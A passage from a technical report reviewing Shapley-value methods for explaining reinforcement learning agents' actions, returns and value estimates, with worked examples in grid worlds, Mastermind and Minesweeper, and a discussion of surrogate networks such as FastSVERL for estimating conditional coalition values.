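| 4 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.08 |

In state 2, observing only *y* makes the agent less likely to go north than observing nothing, because it might be in state 1. The first version therefore gives *y* negative credit. If the features stay hidden, observing *y* helps the agent in states 3 and 4. The steps it saves there equal the steps it wastes in state 2, so the credit is zero.

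Beechey and colleagues average the second version's credits over the steady-state distribution to get one number per feature. They prefer this to averaging over starting states, which would give too much weight to the beginning of an episode. A plain average can rank the features because the return credits, unlike those in the action and value-estimate games, don't generally average to zero.

The reported averages are 1.43 for *x* and 0.64 for *y*, but the credits in the table give 0.86 and 0.36 when we weight state 1 by 1/7 and the other states by 2/7 each. We get the published numbers if we swap the weights of states 1 and 2, which suggests a slip in the original calculation. The *x*-coordinate ranks first either way.

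Hiding features throughout an episode makes the conditional average harder to justify. Its weights come from the fully informed agent, which spends a seventh of its time in state 1. An agent that knew neither coordinate and used the averaged policy would spend half its time there, so the original weight on state 1 would be far too small. It could also reach states the original agent never visits, where some conditional averages may be undefined.

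### Why this action and not that one?

People often want to know why an agent chose one action over another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, propose counterfactual Shapley values for this purpose. The coalition's value is the estimated return after the best action *a*\* minus the estimated return after an alternative *a*:

$$v(C)=Q_C(s_C,a^*)-Q_C(s_C,a).$$

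They train a separate network for each coalition to obtain *Q*<sub>C</sub>, so the objections to retraining apply here too. They also define one version that uses the values of the states the two actions lead to, and another that averages the difference over the alternative actions.

Shapley values are linear, so if we already have the credits for two actions, we can subtract them to get the credits for the difference between the actions. Shi and colleagues argue that earlier uses of Shapley values could not compare specific actions, but this subtraction makes that comparison.

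The published results confirm that each coordinate's counterfactual credit is the difference between its credits for the two actions being compared. In the corner state of the first grid world, the two coordinates get credits of 3.2 and 7.8 for the best action, and 3.2 and 5.8 for the next best. Their counterfactual credits are 0 and 2. The table covers nine states with three alternatives each, and subtraction reproduces all 27 pairs of counterfactual credits to within 0.1, which is consistent with rounding.

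The subtraction can still be worth doing. In the 2 × 2 grid with colored squares, the agent goes north from square 3. The index gets 0.625 for going north and −0.375 for going west, while the color gets 0.125 for both. Subtracting the values for west from those for north gives the index 1 and the color 0, because knowing that the square is green makes both actions more likely by the same amount. An engineer who asked why the agent went north instead of west could therefore ignore the color. The subtraction requires no new characteristic function or retraining.

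A difference between value estimates also doesn't necessarily explain a choice. In Shi and colleagues' first grid world, the best action is to move right in every state. An agent could choose it without knowing either coordinate, so both coordinates would get zero credit in the conditional action and return games. Yet the counterfactual method gives most of the credit to the coordinate that changes when the agent moves right, and Shi and colleagues conclude that this coordinate matters more for the decision. It gets this credit partly because they set the empty coalition's value to zero, although an agent with no information could know that moving right is better.

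Their results for Taxi fail a basic check. In one state, the passenger has arrived and the best action is to drop them off. With an empty coalition worth zero, the credits should add up to the advantage of dropping the passenger off over the average alternative, which can't be negative. But the four published credits, −1.3, −0.4, −0.02 and 0.2, add up to about −1.5. Either the networks' estimates were wrong or the calculation didn't follow the stated definition.

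### Mastermind and Minesweeper

Beechey and colleagues compare all three games in a small version of Mastermind. The agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made from A and B, and it receives a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. After each guess, one clue gives the number of letters in the right position and another gives the number of correct letters in the wrong position. The state has 16 features, which record the guesses and clues so far.

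In the example, the code is AB. The agent first guesses AA, although any first guess would be equally good. The empty bottom row of the board gets large positive credit for this action because it identifies the start of the game, when the agent always guesses AA. The row gets large negative credit for the value estimate because the agent has not yet learned anything about the code. It gets zero credit for the return because every first guess has the same expected return.

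The clue then shows that one letter is in the right position, which leaves AB and BA. The agent guesses BA. The clue gets large positive credit for the action and the return, since it rules out useless guesses. But it gets large negative credit for the value estimate, because a clue of zero would have left only BB. At the last step, the previous guess and its clues identify the code, and they get high credit in all three games.

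The Minesweeper example uses a 4 × 4 board with two mines and about 175,000 possible states. In two successive states, the same square gets the most credit for both the action and the return. In the first state, this square is unopened and the agent's action is to open it. Many squares help to locate the first mine, but only this square's number determines where the second is. In the value-estimate game, opened squares get positive credit and unopened squares get negative credit, since a board with more opened squares usually leaves less uncertainty.

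Two unopened squares that hide mines also get negative return credit in the second state, possibly because knowing a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. Beechey and colleagues checked this by calculating each unopened square's credit for the action of opening that square, and these credits were positive. This supports their explanation but doesn't measure how much of the negative return credit comes from this effect.

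### No tests with users

Neither of the SVERL papers reports a user study, nor do Shi and colleagues. The researchers judge for themselves whether the explanations make sense, mostly in small environments whose workings they already understand. Beechey and colleagues say future work should use user studies to find out whether the explanations help people understand agents and make decisions in practice.

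An error in the 2023 paper shows why the researchers' own judgment isn't enough, because they found a convincing explanation for the wrong numbers. In a Taxi state where the passenger was still waiting, Beechey and colleagues reported that the taxi's *y*-coordinate contributed more to its return than its *x*-coordinate. They reasoned that a taxi that knew only *x* might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and incur a penalty of 10, and that knowing *y* would prevent this. In 2025, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions, and that *x* contributed more.

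## Estimating coalition values for large neural policies

An exact conditional Shapley value combines the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, and each coalition value is an average over states. Beechey and Şimşek therefore give the computation needed for one exact explanation as the number of coalitions times the number of states. Their smallest version of Mastermind has 8 features and 53 states, which gives 256 × 53 = 13,568 terms. Their largest has 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, or about 2 × 10²² terms.

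We can estimate the sum over coalitions by drawing random orders of the features and averaging each feature's gains. A gain in action probability lies between −1 and 1, so the number of orders we need for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of features, *n*. But each order requires *n* + 1 coalition values, and these are much harder to estimate with the conditional approach than with the marginal one.

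### Why marginal values need only samples

The marginal calculation can use the same random sample of recorded states to fill in the unknown features for every coalition and every state we want to explain. With a sample of 100 states, the standard error of an estimated action probability is at most 0.05, however many features are unknown.

The conditional calculation requires the unknown features to follow their distribution given the known ones. That distribution differs for each coalition and each set of known values, and a record of the agent's experience contains samples from it only in states that match those values. If ten known features are independent and each has two equally likely values, only about one recorded state in 1,024 matches all ten.

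Sundararajan and Najmi describe a simple matching procedure for supervised models. For each order of the features, the procedure starts with all the recorded cases. When a feature joins the coalition, the procedure removes the cases whose value for that feature differs from the value in the input being explained, then averages the model's output over the rest. This takes little compute because the model runs only once per recorded case. It works well for the awning controller, whose two features have two values each.

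### When no two states match

Sundararajan and Najmi's main objection to this procedure is that it gives all the features the same credit if every value in a case is unique, which is the problem raised earlier for continuous features.

Suppose a driving policy brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead is less than 25 meters. Its state also includes the outside temperature, which has no effect on the policy and is unrelated to the gap. We have eight recorded states.

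| Gap (m) | Temperature (°C) | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 14.0 | 1 |
| 12.9 | 21.4 | 1 |
| 18.1 | 14.2 | 1 |
| 17.5 | 21.1 | 1 |
| 31.2 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 32.7 | 21.3 | 0 |
| 38.4 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 37.7 | 21.2 | 0 |

We want to explain why the policy brakes in the first state. No other state has a temperature of exactly 14.0 degrees, so the temperature alone seems to identify the state and predict braking with certainty. Accepting near matches fixes this only if we choose a sensible tolerance. In the table below, the value is 1 when both features are known and 0.5 when neither is.

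| Which states count as matching | Gap only | Temperature only | Credit to gap | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gap within 1 m, temperature within 0.5° | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gap within 20 m, temperature within 0.5° | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The middle row is correct. When the tolerance for the gap is too wide, the known gap no longer determines whether the policy brakes, so the temperature gets credit for the remaining uncertainty.

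Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same problem in their diabetes data. They report that adding a tiny amount of noise gave all ten features identical credits, although the linear model used only three. They also tried counting patients as matches if each known feature was within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The two thresholds gave different credits, and they found no clear way to choose between them.

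Matching states within a tolerance also stops working as coalitions grow. If each feature's tolerance keeps a fifth of the states and the features are independent, ten known features together keep about one state in ten million. Chen and colleagues conclude that matching gives poor estimates in practice. Assuming that the features are jointly Gaussian removes the need for matches and gives a formula that is quick to compute, but the estimates can be badly biased if the assumption is wrong.

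### Generating the unknown features

More flexible estimators fall into two families, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls Monte Carlo and regression-based. Monte Carlo methods sample the unknown features many times and average the model's outputs, while regression methods predict that average directly. Frye and colleagues developed one estimator of each kind for supervised models.

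Their Monte Carlo method uses a variational autoencoder, a type of network that compresses each case into a short random code *z* and reconstructs the case from the code. It has three parts. An encoder turns a complete case into a distribution over codes, a decoder turns a code back into a case, and a second encoder receives only the known features. Training improves the reconstructions and pulls the second encoder's distribution toward the first's. In this report's notation, the learned distribution is

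$$\hat p(s'\mid s_C)=\int p_{\text{dec}}(s'\mid z)\,r(z\mid s_C)\,dz.$$

To estimate a coalition value, we draw codes from *r*, decode them into complete cases, run the model on these and average its outputs.

In supervised learning, one generative model can serve every classifier trained on the same data. This advantage is smaller for policies, because a retrained policy may visit different states. Beechey and colleagues suggested using the method to learn a policy's conditional state distribution from a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past steps, but they didn't test it.

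### Learning the average with a surrogate

Frye and colleagues' second method trains a surrogate model *g* to predict the original model's output from masked inputs. For a policy, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\pi(S,a)-g(S_C,a)\bigr|^2,$$

averaged over states, actions and coalitions. The unknown features are set to a marker such as −1. The surrogate meets this marker throughout its training, so it can learn to treat it as "unknown", which the original network can't.

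The surrogate learns a conditional average without ever being given one as a target, because the same masked input is paired with different targets during training. Suppose the awning's previous command was to lower and the sensor reading is hidden. The controller's probability of lowering is 1 in 90% of the matching states and 0 in the other 10%, but the surrogate has to give the same answer for all of them. The average squared error is 0.1 for an answer of 1 and 0.25 for an answer of 0.5. It is lowest at the conditional average of 0.9, where it equals 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

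So even a perfect surrogate has a positive loss, equal to the variance of the policy's output among matching states. The surrogate's accuracy depends on how far its loss exceeds this minimum, which we usually don't know. The table shows the mean squared errors that Frye and colleagues measured on held-out data.

| Data | Marginal filling | Generative model | Surrogate | Matching cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
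| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

Matching gives a good estimate of the minimum for the drug survey. The surrogate exceeds that estimate by 0.0005, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 in a coalition value, and the generative model exceeds it by 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1. The surrogate did best on the other three datasets, but nobody knows how close it came to the minimum.

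The surrogate also varied less when Frye and colleagues repeated the training, and it needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations to reach the same precision. But each new model needs its own surrogate.

### FastSVERL

Beechey and Şimşek applied the surrogate to reinforcement learning in FastSVERL, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025. FastSVERL trains one network to estimate the coalition values and a second to turn them into credits. It covers all three games, those for actions, returns and value estimates.

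For the action game, the first network is a masked surrogate of the policy. It trains on states recorded while the agent follows its policy, with actions and coalitions drawn at random. Beechey and Şimşek found that markers far outside the range of the features made training unstable, so they used values just outside it.

They prove that a flexible enough surrogate with the lowest possible loss gives exact conditional values if every coalition has a nonzero chance of appearing in training. In practice, how often each coalition appears also matters, as it did for the Connect Four agents. Frye and colleagues sampled coalitions using the weights from the Shapley formula.

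The second network takes a state and an action and outputs the credits of all *n* features at once. It doesn't calculate gains. Instead it uses another description of Shapley values, as the numbers whose sums best fit the coalition values:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{C}p(C)\Bigl[v(C)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad p(C)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}.$$

The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions, and the credits must add up to *v*(*F*) − *v*(∅), where *F* is the full set of features. The weights favor very small and very large coalitions. With 36 features, a sampled coalition is about nine times as likely to contain one feature as 18.

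A network trained on this loss won't satisfy the efficiency condition exactly, so FastSVERL corrects its output afterward. It subtracts the sum of the predicted credits from the required total and adds an equal share of the difference to each feature:

$$\phi_i=\hat\phi_i+\frac1n\Bigl(\pi(s,a)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_j\hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

The awning example shows why this works. The coalition values were 0.5 with neither feature known, 1 with the reading, 0.9 with the previous command and 1 with both. Without the efficiency condition, the best fit gives the reading 0.5 and the command 0.4. These add up to 0.9 but should total 0.5, so we subtract 0.2 from each and get the conditional credits of 0.3 and 0.2. With more than two features, the correction is still the same for each one, because the weights depend only on the size of the coalition and not on which features are in it.

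Once both networks are trained, explaining another state takes a single run of the second network, whereas sampling must start again for each state and after each change to the policy.

### Returns

A surrogate alone isn't enough to estimate coalition values in the return game, because hiding features in one state can change what happens later. Estimating the values separately for every combination of state and coalition would mean solving 2ⁿ × |𝒮| reinforcement learning problems.

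FastSVERL trains a single value network to estimate the expected return for every pair of state to explain and coalition. The network evaluates a conditioned policy, which is the return game's modified policy with the state to explain and the coalition as extra inputs. The surrogate supplies this policy's action probabilities in the state to explain. The value network takes the same two extra inputs.

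We can train the value network in two ways. One is to have the agent act under the conditioned policy, drawing a new state to explain and a new coalition at each step, and train the network on the results. The other is to train the network to predict the value of each action from steps the agent has already recorded, then average these values using the surrogate's action probabilities. The network learned faster with the second method in the tests, but that method only works if the recorded steps cover the states the conditioned policy would reach.

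The conditioned policy matters most when an agent can return to the state being explained. In Mastermind it can't, because every guess adds a row to the board. What the agent knew in that state has no effect after the action, so one ordinary estimate of each action's value would be enough for every coalition. A seven-state grid world is a better test, because an agent that makes an invalid move stays in place. FastSVERL's errors were low there too.

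### Single samples instead of a surrogate

Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the surrogate. Each time the second network's loss required *v*(*C*), they drew one matching state *s*′ and used π(*s*′, *a*) instead.

One draw can be far from the average, but the errors cancel over many updates. As in the earlier proof about the conditional average, using single draws only adds the variance of the policy's output among matching states to the expected squared error. This variance doesn't depend on the credits, so the same credits minimize the loss whether it uses single draws or the average. Beechey and Şimşek omit the variance term from their proof and treat the two losses as equal, but this doesn't affect their conclusion.

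In the smallest Mastermind game, this variant halved the total training time. It finished before the standard version had started training its second network, and it was as accurate as training on exact coalition values. It saved little time for returns, where learning the value network takes most of the time.

But the matching states came from a replay buffer and had to agree exactly on the known features. If the features are continuous, the only match will usually be the original state, and the network will learn to give every feature equal credit. So the variant has the same sparsity problem the surrogate was meant to avoid.

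### Accuracy in small games, convergence in large ones

Beechey and Şimşek name their Mastermind games by the code length, the number of guesses and the number of letters available. In Mastermind-222, which has 8 features and 53 states, they could compare their estimates of the return credits, and of both kinds of coalition value behind them, with exact values. Over 20 runs, all the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is large for a credit of 0.2, so the threshold isn't very demanding.

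They also checked action and value-estimate credits in Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and over 100,000 states and is about as large as exact calculation allows. The errors were again low.

In experiments on grid worlds with different numbers of dimensions, the training needed to reach a loss of 0.01 grew roughly as a power of the number of states when the number of features was fixed. Adding features without changing the number of states made little difference.

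Exact values were not available for the three largest games, so Beechey and Şimşek checked only whether training stabilized. The table gives the number of updates for the action game, averaged over 10 runs.

| Game | Features | States, at least | Updates for the surrogate | Updates for the credit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| Mastermind-453 | 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
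| Mastermind-463 | 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of states grows more than 6,000-fold from the first row to the last, while the training required barely changes. However, most of those states may never occur. Each version of the game has 81 possible codes. If the trained agent always makes its top-rated guess, the code determines the whole game, so at most 81 different games are possible. In Mastermind-463, such an agent would act on at most 1 + 81 × 5 = 406 boards, and the conditional average involves only those.

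For such an agent, we could also check the accuracy by playing all 81 games, calculating coalition values exactly by matching, and estimating the credits on a few boards by sampling orders. Beechey and Şimşek report no such check and say that accuracy in these games can't be validated.

The final losses don't settle the question. In Mastermind-463, the surrogate's loss was 0.0037. If the agent always makes its top-rated guess, a surrogate that gave all 81 guesses equal probability would have a loss of about 0.012. The trained surrogate had clearly learned something, but the minimum possible loss is unknown.

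The credit network usually can't reach a loss of zero either, because sums of credits can't reproduce a game in which features interact. In the three-party parliament, the best fit gives each party a credit of 0.4. It predicts 0.4 for a single party, whose value is 0, and 0.8 for a pair, whose value is 1. The loss is 0.1, even though the efficiency correction turns these credits into the exact Shapley values of one third.

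Beechey and Şimşek also show the credits for one board in Mastermind-463. The agent has guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and its next guess is CCCB. The recent guesses get the most credit. The first gets almost none because, according to Beechey and Şimşek, it is now redundant.

The first clue is logically necessary, because the clues to the second, third and fourth guesses fit both CCCB and CCBC, and only the first clue rules out CCBC. Its low credit could still be correct. The agent may choose CCCC as its second guess only after certain first clues, in which case the later guesses reveal what the first clue was. The low credit could also be an error in the surrogate, and we can't tell which without exact values.

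### How errors reach the credits

In the small games, the credits were less accurate when the second network learned from an estimated surrogate than when it learned from exact coalition values. Attributing returns adds another stage of estimation, because errors in the action probabilities affect the estimated returns, which then affect the credits.

Suppose a surrogate for the awning gives 0.8 instead of 0.9 when only the previous command is known. The credits become 0.35 for the reading and 0.15 for the command, instead of 0.3 and 0.2. They still add up to 0.5, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake. An error in *v*(∅), however, would change the total.

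The efficiency correction can't fix errors like these. It makes the credits add up by shifting them all by the same amount, which leaves the differences between features unchanged. A credit network can also fit a bad surrogate perfectly, because its training loss measures how well it explains the surrogate's coalition values, which may differ from the policy's.

Chen and colleagues consider surrogates and generative models the most promising ways to estimate conditional values, but note that the estimates' accuracy is hard to measure because the true values are known only in very simple cases.

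### Data from earlier policies

When running the finished agent to collect new states is impractical or impossible, the only record may be the replay buffer from its training, most of which comes from earlier versions of the policy. Those versions visited different states, so a surrogate trained on the buffer learns averages that weight states by how often they appear in the buffer rather than how often the finished agent visits them.

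The standard remedy is to multiply each state's loss by the ratio of its frequency under the final policy to its frequency in the buffer. Beechey and Şimşek start from this ratio, but neither frequency is known. They replace it with a ratio of action probabilities,

$$w=\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)},$$

where π<sub>t</sub> is the policy that took action *a*<sub>t</sub> at the time.

This weight doesn't correct the frequencies of the states. The loss depends on the state but not on the recorded action, so what matters is the average weight within each state. As long as the earlier policy could have taken every action the final policy might take, that average is

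$$\sum_a \pi_t(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_t(s,a)}=\sum_a\pi(s,a)=1.$$

Suppose the earlier policy spent 80% of its time in state X and 20% in state Y, while the final policy does the reverse. The correct weights are 0.25 for X and 4 for Y. The action weights average 1 in both states, so the expected loss still counts X four times as heavily as Y. The agent chose the recorded action after it reached the state, so weighting by that action can't correct for how likely the final policy was to get there, which depends on its earlier actions. Multiplying the ratios for all the actions that led to the state would give a valid correction, but these products vary wildly in long episodes.

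In Mastermind-222, the action weights reduced the surrogate's error, but the error was still higher than with new data from the final policy. In the seven-state grid world, the raw weights did worse than no weights. Dividing the weights by their total in each batch gave the best results from old data, and Beechey and Şimşek did this in their other experiments with old data.

The improvement may be a side effect of which steps the weighting keeps. If the final policy is deterministic, every recorded step with a different action gets a weight of zero, which removes most of the data from policies that disagreed with the final one. The few remaining steps from those policies get very large weights, which keeps the average at 1, but dividing by the batch total limits their influence. Training then relies more on steps where the earlier policy already behaved like the final one. This can help,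 but it doesn't guarantee the right state frequencies. When a simulator is available, running the final policy and recording new states is safer.

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation networks alongside the agent. When these networks got only one or two updates for each update to the agent, their errors in Mastermind-222 rose sharply as the agent improved. With 10 or 50 updates, the errors stayed fairly low. Keeping explanations current can therefore require far more updates than training the agent does.

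### Continuous states

FastSVERL's tests all used discrete states. Beechey and Şimşek say their method adapts readily to continuous actions, but they call continuous states a key challenge because a replay buffer covers a large continuous space only sparsely. They suggest learning a model of the state distribution, as Frye and colleagues did.

A surrogate doesn't need exact matches, since a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. But a large network trained repeatedly on a small record could memorize it. In the braking example, it could learn to predict braking at 14.0 degrees but not at 14.1, and both features would again get equal credit. A surrogate for continuous features should therefore be tested on states it wasn't trained on, where its loss would reveal the memorization.

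After FastSVERL, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which estimates coalition values for agents with continuous states and actions. They explain the agent's value function, which they build from kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two states are. This form lets them calculate the average over unknown features with matrix algebra instead of sampling.

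Their formula uses an ordinary average of the unknown features for marginal values and a kernel regression on the known features for conditional values, although the abstract swaps the two labels. Exact regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number of recorded states, but standard approximations reduce this.

The kernel defines which states are similar, so choosing it raises the same problem as choosing a tolerance. The method also requires a value function built from suitable kernels, so it can't be applied to an ordinary, already trained neural policy. Li and colleagues use the credits to guide the agent's learning and report higher returns in three control tasks, but higher returns don't show that the credits are accurate.

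Qian and colleagues reduce the number of features instead. For Atari games, they use a network to compress the screen into 16 numbers and divide the policy's output among those. Sixteen features have only 65,536 coalitions, which makes the sum in the Shapley formula manageable. The average over states is still hard to compute, because the 16 numbers are continuous and exact matches will be rare. The credits also go to learned features, so someone has to work out what each feature represents before using the credits to explain the policy in terms of the game.
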